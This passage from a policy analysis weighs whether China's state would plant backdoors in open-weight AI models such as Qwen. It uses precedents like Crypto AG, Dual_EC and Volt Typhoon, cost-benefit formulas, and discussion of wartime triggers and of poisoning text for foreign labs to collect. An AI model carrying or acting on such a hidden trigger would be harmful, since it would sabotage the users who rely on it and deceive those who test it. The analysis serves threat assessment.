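The comparison has limits, however. Officials were trying to keep Chinese travellers' data away from foreigners, which the party treats as a matter of domestic security. They might not accept as much economic damage for a chance to read another country's files. They may also have underestimated the damage. In March 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He, then China's top economic official, tried to calm investors by promising to finish the crackdown on internet platforms quickly and to support listings abroad. Didi could register new users again in January 2023. Leaders eventually listened to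 the economic officials, but most of the damage had been done by then.

### The promise to stop stealing trade secrets

The main counter-example is Xi Jinping's 2015 agreement with Barack Obama on hacking to steal companies' secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" such theft for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. China's relationship with its largest foreign customer was at stake, and Obama was publicly preparing penalties a week before Xi's visit.

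The hacking did fall. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, reviewed 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that monthly intrusions dropped from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Security executives and government advisers took this as a sign that Beijing was keeping its word, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

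But most of the decline in Chinese economic espionage came before Xi's promise. FireEye dates its start to mid-2014, more than a year earlier. An analysis in The Cipher Brief counted over 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the agreement, and a handful afterwards. By that count, roughly two-thirds of the decline came before the agreement. The analysis concluded that the agreement locked in a trend already well under way.

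#### Why the hacking fell

There are several explanations, and they have different implications for backdoors.

Of the possible explanations for the decline in Chinese hacking, American pressure best supports the argument that Beijing would show restraint. In February 2013 an American security company publicly traced years of theft from companies to a unit of the People's Liberation Army. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five of the army's officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with this kind of hacking. The decline began soon after the indictments. If exposure and threats caused it, Beijing does cut back on spying when the consequences become too serious.

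Xi was also reorganising the army and punishing officers who used state resources for their own benefit. Some officers may have been hacking privately, stealing secrets to sell to Chinese companies. Xi had other reasons to stop that kind of theft, so a drop in it would be weak evidence of how Beijing weighs its reputation.

The remaining possibility is that the hackers got better at hiding. FireEye could count only the break-ins it or its customers detected. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, reported that much of the industrial espionage had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilful and chose their targets more carefully. Fewer detected break-ins could therefore have done just as much harm.

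FireEye thought the reforms, the exposure and the American pressure had all contributed. It found no coordinated change in how the groups operated, though one would expect such a change if Xi had simply ordered them all to stop. Some replaced their tools after researchers exposed them, one stopped attacking American organisations but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan, and another carried on stealing from chemical companies.

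#### The later violations

In spring 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative accused China of breaking the 2015 espionage agreement in a report that helped justify new tariffs, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018). CNAS (2018), however, found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement's terms, partly because the terms were so vague. Navigation technology, for example, can help both an army and a manufacturer, so an outsider can rarely prove that a thief wanted it for commercial reasons.

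In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He added that the number of attacks had still dropped dramatically since 2015, VentureBeat reported. The Council on Foreign Relations gave the most cynical interpretation, that Beijing had always meant to continue and "just intended to stop getting caught".

Both of Joyce's statements can be true. Beijing seems to have cut back for a few years on the noisy hacking that embarrassed it most, while keeping some quieter operations. If it treated AI models the same way, it would avoid crude backdoors that a tester might find but would still consider a well-hidden one.

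The commercial hacking covered by the 2015 agreement resembles planting a backdoor in that both are secret operations that Beijing could deny. But in 2015 China risked American sanctions rather than the loss of customers for a Chinese product. A backdoor in Qwen would put a Chinese company's reputation directly at risk, which stealing designs from an American manufacturer did not, so Beijing has a reason for restraint with its models that it did not have then. However, no government has threatened sanctions specifically for backdoors in models, and such threats probably made Beijing take commercial hacking seriously.

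### Who would decide, and who would pay

A backdoor would more likely start inside an agency that would get most of the benefits and suffer little of the harm. These cases don't account for this because they present Beijing as a single decision-maker weighing both.

Suppose a backdoor would give China access worth 10, with a 20 percent chance of exposure that would do 100 in damage to the country. The expected loss is 20, so a leader who considered the whole country's interests should refuse. But if the intelligence service would suffer only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is 2, and it would want to go ahead. The figures are invented, but the imbalance is realistic, because the Ministry of State Security doesn't sell cloud services and nobody judges its officers by how many foreigners download Qwen.

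How much this matters depends on how closely the leadership supervises its spies, since an officer with a contact inside an AI lab might plant a backdoor without asking permission. FireEye warned against thinking of Chinese hackers as a single, tightly directed force, because the groups it followed included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. Some analysts also blamed rogue actors in the army and intelligence services for much of the sophisticated hacking of American targets, according to the EastWest Institute's *The China-U.S. Cyber Spying Deal*.

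Xi has since tightened his control, reportedly with the help of the 2015 agreement, which the EastWest Institute says he invoked to push reforms and root out corruption in both services. According to a CrowdStrike report described in the Christian Science Monitor, Xi was also giving more power over digital operations to the Ministry of State Security and the police ministry, possibly to control the army more tightly. An unauthorised backdoor is probably less likely now than in 2013. But these changes strengthened the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service and the most obvious candidate to propose an authorised one.

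#### Whether other ministries could stop it

Xi can overrule his security officials for the sake of foreign relations. War on the Rocks reports that shortly before the 2015 summit, a long-time China watcher who had been talking to army officers in Beijing wrote that no agreement on hacking would be possible, but Xi made one.

It is less clear that diplomats could have stopped the hacking without him. When the two governments set up regular talks on cybercrime, China's side included the Ministry of State Security and the police ministry. Including them may have been sensible, since a promise about hacking means little unless the hackers' bosses take part. But it also meant the foreign ministry was not the only one speaking for China, even in diplomatic talks.

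The economic ministries are a weaker check than the case for restraint requires. That case relies on officials who promote Chinese technology to object when spies put it at risk. In the Log4j affair, the industry ministry instead punished Alibaba for failing to supply information that can reach the spies. Its officials may have seen this as ordinary cybersecurity work and given little thought to foreign opinion, and they might react very differently to a plan to sabotage Qwen. Still, a ministry that promotes the software industry won't necessarily defend the reputation of Chinese software.

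Secrecy would also make a backdoor harder for other officials to stop. Liu He could step in after the crackdown on Didi because it was public, but officials who opposed a backdoor would have to learn of it before the release.

The officers behind a backdoor might still fear for their careers. Xi has personally called for AI to be a trusted tool, so a scandal would embarrass him as well as Alibaba. Because he can end any official's career, that fear may restrain an agency more than any objection from the Commerce Ministry. It would most restrain officers acting on their own, and would have hardly any effect if Xi had approved the plan.

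### Crypto AG and Dual_EC

Western intelligence agencies have done something closer to planting a backdoor in a trusted product than anything publicly proven about China.

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made encryption machines, which governments used to protect diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The reports drew on the agencies' internal histories. More than 120 countries bought from Crypto AG, including Iran, India and Pakistan. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, partly because they feared exposure, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

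Customers trusted the company largely because it was Swiss and therefore neutral, so the Americans and Germans were risking Switzerland's reputation rather than their own. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993, so the Swiss state was not simply a victim. Most of the company's ordinary employees did not know about the arrangement.

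Suspicion alone did surprisingly little damage to Crypto AG. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen and held him for nine months, and he later talked publicly about his doubts. Some customers left, but the company survived for another quarter of a century. The Soviet Union and China had never bought its machines, which fits the pattern that the best-defended targets avoid a rival's products.

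Of all these cases, Crypto AG most resembles a backdoor in a champion's model, although outsiders could not easily copy and study its machines, whereas anyone can copy and study Qwen's weights. The case also suggests that a Chinese agency that wanted to protect Qwen's reputation could try to plant its backdoor in somebody else's model, for example by publishing poisoned text for a European or American lab to collect. The argument about reputation tends to overlook this option, which means that concern for the champion labs might move the sabotage elsewhere instead of preventing it.

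#### A weakness in a published standard

Dual_EC is closer to open weights in that everyone could read it. NIST, the American standards agency, published it in 2006 as a method of generating the unguessable numbers that encryption depends on. The NSA had helped write it.

The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number *s*, outputs *s*Q, and uses *s*P to produce its next secret. Normally nobody can work out *s*P from *s*Q. But if whoever chose the points knew a number *e* for which P = *e*Q, they could multiply the visible *s*Q by *e* to get *s*P and predict everything the generator would produce from then on.

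Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They could show that such a number existed but not that anyone had kept it. Similarly, a tester today might show that a model behaves oddly but not that anyone meant it to. The method was still an official standard in September 2013, when the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then told people to stop using the method and later removed it from the standard.

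The United States had a lot of trust to lose, since companies and governments worldwide rely on NIST's standards. The NSA risked that trust anyway, relying on the reputation of a civilian agency with different interests. Lawyers and elected overseers did not prevent it. This makes it harder to argue that a valuable reputation alone would deter Beijing, particularly as China's intelligence services face much weaker oversight.

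The NSA also lost control of its backdoor. In 2015 the American company Juniper announced that someone had altered the software in its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced the point Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC with one of their own, which let them read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect. A trained backdoor in a model would be harder to take over in this way, but anyone who worked out its trigger could use it.

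The damage to American standards was real but limited. When the NSA later proposed two new encryption methods, Simon and Speck, as international standards, delegates from allied countries including Germany and Japan distrusted its motives, and the International Organization for Standardization rejected both in 2018. But most of the world still uses NIST's other encryption standards, which cryptographers had studied for years and which would have been slow and expensive to replace. Beijing might find that somewhat encouraging. However, DeepSeek released its first models only in 2023, and most of its customers could switch to another lab's model far more easily than a bank could replace its encryption.

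## When covert access would outweigh credibility, in peace and in war

The NSA's gamble with Dual_EC made sense only if the access was worth more than the trust it put at risk. A Chinese government considering a backdoor in Qwen would face the same comparison, and one inequality sets out its terms. Planting the backdoor pays if

G − A > p × L

- *G* is the value of everything the backdoor would let China steal or disrupt.
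- *A* is the value of whatever part of that China could get anyway, for example by hacking or through hosted services.
- *p* is the chance that someone finds the backdoor and convincingly blames the Chinese state.
- *L* is the influence China would then lose, including influence it would otherwise have had in later years.

The left side is what the backdoor adds, and the right side is Beijing's expected loss. Nobody outside the Chinese government can measure any of the four terms, and officials inside it could only guess at some of them, so the numbers in the examples below are invented.

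### The inequality with numbers

Suppose again that a backdoor has a 5 percent chance of exposure each year, so that *p* is about 40 percent over ten years.

Suppose also that Chinese models bring 1 unit of influence a year, and that leaders value each year's influence at 0.9 times the previous year's, because they care more about the near future and can't be sure the influence will last. Starting from next year, *L* is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or 9 in total. The expected loss is 40 percent of 9, or 3.6. The backdoor would have to add more than 3.6 years' worth of influence to be worth planting.

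Leaders who thought war was near might expect many foreign customers to drop Chinese models once the fighting started, whether or not anyone had found a backdoor. If they therefore counted each year for only half as much as the one before, *L* would be 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which adds up to 1. The net gain would then have to exceed only 0.4.

Halving every year is an extreme assumption. For leaders who would otherwise use a yearly factor of 0.9, it implies about a 44 percent chance each year of a war that wipes out all the influence. A 10 percent yearly chance would lower the factor to 0.81.

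| What leaders expect | Value of each year relative to the one before | L | Net gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting peace | 0.9 | 9 | 3.6 |
| A 10% chance of war each year | 0.81 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| War soon | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |

If a backdoor could reach secrets worth 10, and hackers could get 8 of that without it, its net gain would be 2. That would be too small to justify risking China's credibility in lasting peace, but large enough if the yearly chance of war were 10 percent. A fairly modest fear of war could therefore change Beijing's decision.

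The simple product overstates the expected loss, because a backdoor exposed in its eighth year would not undo the influence China had already enjoyed. Allowing for that lowers the expected loss from 3.6 to a little over 2.

A coming war would make planting a backdoor more attractive mainly if the backdoor would produce results quickly or during the war itself. One meant to collect secrets steadily for ten years would lose value, as would the influence China gains from its open models, because American companies would probably stop running Chinese models once the war began. With both worth less, Beijing's decision might not change.

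### When to use a backdoor already in place

Once a backdoor is in place, its owner still has to decide when to trigger it. Using it may give it away, but the target may stop running the model while the owner waits. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice for any secret means of exploiting a weakness in someone's computers. Their model uses four quantities:

- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that the tool will still work next year if its owner leaves it alone. It is unrelated to the small *p* in the inequality.
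- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now.
- The weight *w* is how much a gain next year counts compared with the same gain today.
- The value *V* is what the tool is worth to an owner who uses it at the best times.

The owner knows what is at stake today but not when the next crisis will come. Using the tool now is worth today's stakes plus *wSV*, the value of possibly being able to use it again, while holding it is worth *wPV*. The owner should therefore use the tool when today's stakes exceed *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, the future value that using it puts at risk.

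Suppose *w* is 0.9, *P* is 0.9 and *S* is 0.3. The stakes are 1 in an ordinary year, but each year has a 10 percent chance of a crisis in which they are 20. For an owner who waits for a crisis,

V = 0.1 × (20 + 0.9 × 0.3 × V) + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.9 × V)

which gives a *V* of about 8.2. The threshold is 0.9 × 0.6 × 8.2, or about 4.4. Ordinary stakes of 1 fall well short of that, so the owner should wait. An owner who used the tool every year would have one worth only about 4.

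Waiting makes sense here because an unused backdoor nearly always survives. If customers replaced their models so quickly that an unused backdoor had only an even chance of being useful a year later, *P* would be 0.5 and the threshold would fall to about 0.7. Even an ordinary year's stakes would exceed that, so waiting would no longer make sense. The backdoor would also be worth about 4 instead of 8.2, so planting it would be less attractive.

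Stealth has the opposite effect to persistence. If *P* stayed at 0.9 but the backdoor stole documents so quietly that *S* was 0.8, the threshold would be just over 0.9, and the owner should start stealing at once. By contrast, an agent that shut down a port would attract investigators immediately. A backdoor for spying is therefore likely to be used early, while one for sabotage is worth saving for a crisis, provided the target keeps running the same model.

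This example leaves out the labs' reputation, although Axelrod and Iliev say that an owner should count the political effects of breaking an emerging norm. Triggering the backdoor in the first example lowers its chance of surviving the year from 0.9 to 0.3. If the public learned of the backdoor whenever it failed to survive, triggering it would raise the chance of losing influence worth 9 by 60 percentage points, adding an expected loss of 5.4. The ordinary stakes needed to justify using it would then rise from 4.4 to nearly 10.

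#### How well the model fits past cases

The model fits Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. The worm relied on four previously unknown software flaws, so a fix for any of them might have stopped it from working. But its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. In the model, poor persistence and good stealth are both reasons to use a weapon early, and the attackers apparently used Stuxnet as soon as they could.

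Axelrod and Iliev noted that the Chinese army used its hacking tools for everyday espionage even though vigilant targets often caught it. They suggested that the army might have expected the tools to become useless soon anyway, or expected at least some victims to take years to notice.

Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had acted too early in 2010, using up a powerful means of coercion on a minor dispute with Japan. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China stopped exporting rare earths, the metals that electronics and car makers need. China controlled 97 percent of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in producing rare earths elsewhere.

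That verdict now looks too harsh, since China used rare-earth controls against the United States to great effect in 2025. The episode still shows that Beijing doesn't always save its leverage for a major crisis. It also shows that customers may remain dependent on a supplier that has given them good reason to leave, though replacing a mine takes far longer than replacing a language model.

### Planting a backdoor for a war over Taiwan

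A war between China and the United States would most likely be over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. A lab cannot add a backdoor to copies of a model that foreign companies already run, so a backdoor meant for that war would have to be in a model released early enough for the targets to adopt it beforehand. Beijing would therefore risk its reputation in peacetime, when it has the most to lose, for a benefit it would get only if war came.

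Covert access could bring a large benefit in war. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a war game in which the Chinese side concentrated its first cyberattacks on ports on the American West Coast and disrupted them for three to five days. Even a delay that short can matter when troops and munitions have to reach ships, and congestion at a few terminals can spread to trucks, trains and warehouses. An American official quoted in The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) said China had concluded from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that it would need to move quickly once an invasion began. A few days' disruption at the start would help an army with that plan more than one expecting a long war.

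#### How near war seems

The same article reports that American officials consider an invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely, even though they believe Xi told the army to be ready by 2027. An anti-corruption campaign has delayed the army's preparations, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials think Beijing may be more inclined to use force if the Democratic Progressive Party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins again.

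American intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment, quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), also found that Beijing had no "fixed timeline" for unification and that Chinese officials knew an invasion would carry a high risk of failure. The director of national intelligence told senators that China would probably try to create the conditions for peaceful unification instead, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

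If Chinese leaders see the timing similarly, they have little reason to plant a wartime backdoor now. If a backdoor has a 50 percent chance of remaining useful each year, one released in late 2026 would have a one in four chance of still being useful in late 2028. Beijing could put a new backdoor in every major release, but each would leave permanent evidence in copies it couldn't recall. If each compromised release had an independent 5 percent chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure across ten releases would be about 40 percent.

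A government that had secretly decided to go to war in a year or two would be most tempted to plant backdoors. If the risk of exposure were 5 percent a year, it would total only about 10 percent over two years, so with *L* at 1 the net gain would only have to exceed 0.1 to justify them. If Beijing were also planning to end its best open releases around then, as the Takshashila forecast suggests it might, it would have even less to protect.

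Such a government would still face practical problems. Rising tension would make American companies and agencies warier of Chinese models just when Beijing wanted them to install a new one. An unplanned crisis, such as a collision at sea, would leave no time to plant a backdoor.

The backdoor would also need a trigger that worked at the right moment. It couldn't rely on a preset date, because nobody training the model could be sure when the invasion would happen. News of a blockade might work as a trigger instead, but a military exercise or a company's emergency drill could then set off the sabotage years early. An outside signal would avoid that problem, but it might never reach an agent on a closed network, where sabotage through a model would add most to what hackers can already do.

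### Volt Typhoon

Investigations of the hacking group Volt Typhoon provide strong evidence that China prepares for a possible war by getting into American networks years in advance.

In February 2024, American agencies led by CISA, the country's cyber-defence agency, published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. They had confirmed that a Chinese state-sponsored group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, the Pacific island with major American bases. They concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt the machinery those organisations run. It had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

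The conclusion about sabotage rests on the hackers' behaviour, since no public document states their orders. Spies normally copy files, but these hackers did little after getting in except explore the network and renew their stolen passwords. In one case they probably copied a network's password database from three central servers over four years. The agencies found that in some networks the hackers could have reached the controls for energy and water systems. Microsoft had been more cautious in May 2023, when it had only medium confidence that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis (Bamber and Shelley, 2026, *Major Cyber Incident*).

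Publicity and police action have not stopped the group. American authorities disrupted one of its networks of hijacked devices in early 2024. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group then relied more on a method researchers call Silent Train. The hackers route their traffic through a short-lived chain of compromised routers and office equipment. They can build a new chain in under two minutes, and their sessions last about four hours on average. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecoms company Lumen, has notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors, ports and railways.

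China denies all of this. In *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (October 2024), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said two earlier reports by Chinese institutions had revealed Volt Typhoon to be an international ransomware group. The Wall Street Journal later reported that, at a secret meeting that December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the newspaper's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", though most of the American delegation took them as an admission. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025), a ministry spokesman called the story "complete disinformation" and accused the United States of attacking Chinese infrastructure.

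The American account is more convincing. Agencies from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand co-signed the 2024 findings, and a private company's later research supports them. A ransomware gang would have little reason to stay hidden in a water company's network for five years without demanding money. The reported admission is weaker evidence, because it depends on anonymous accounts of a vague remark.

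#### What it implies for AI models

Volt Typhoon is good evidence that someone in the Chinese state values wartime disruption enough to invest in it for years and to continue after exposure. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, that American attempts to deter these operations have not changed China's behaviour. This is evidence against the view that Beijing would consider it too provocative to prepare for sabotage in peacetime.

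It is weaker evidence that Beijing would use its own AI labs. The hackers mostly exploited equipment from foreign companies such as Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, whose customers blame the manufacturer or the hackers for breaches. No major Chinese company lost sales, so *L* was close to zero. Beijing may still hesitate to sabotage a Chinese product it wants the whole world to buy.

The hacking also reduces Beijing's need for a backdoor, because existing access to ports and power companies is part of *A*. A military planner might still want a second way in, in case defenders expelled the hackers shortly before a war. Ferren and colleagues write that AI now finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can fix them, but that it can also strengthen software on a large scale. If defenders eventually gained more from AI than attackers did, ordinary hacking would get harder and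 a backdoor in a model would become more useful.

### What China could still lose in a war

China would keep some of its influence even in a war. CNAS (2026) considers American sanctions almost certain in a Taiwan conflict, but calls cooperation from Singapore, India and Germany "far from guaranteed". If those countries stayed out, their companies might still buy Chinese technology, and Beijing would badly want their governments to stay neutral.

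Triggering a backdoor in a Qwen model used by American ports would put China's open-source AI reputation at risk. An Indian bank running the same version of Qwen would have the same backdoor in its own copy. If the hacking group Volt Typhoon disrupted the ports instead, the bank would have no comparable reason to distrust Qwen. So even during a war, Beijing would have some reason to prefer hacking to a backdoor when either could work.

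### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas assume a single decision-maker who bears the whole loss. If peace lasted, an intelligence service that bore only a tenth of the loss would need a net gain of 0.36 instead of 3.6. Xi's purges have also left the Central Military Commission with only two active members, including him, so fewer senior officers could object to a reckless plan.

They also ignore the trust that Beijing has already lost in countries such as Australia, South Korea and Taiwan. Lawfare notes that governments there have banned DeepSeek from official devices.

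Leaders can also underestimate the risk of exposure. If an intelligence service told them that the yearly chance was 1 percent when it was really 5 percent, they would put the ten-year risk at about 10 percent and require a net gain of only 0.9. They might then approve a backdoor that they would have rejected with better information. Discovery could also escalate a crisis, because American officials who found sabotage code in a port's systems might conclude that an attack was about to begin.

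Finally, in the inequality, a 40 percent chance of losing 9 counts the same as a certain loss of 3.6. A leader who dreaded public humiliation would want a bigger gain before taking that chance, while one comfortable with gambling might accept a smaller one. In a Hoover Institution paper on defending Taiwan, Freymann warns that nobody knows how much risk Xi would tolerate.
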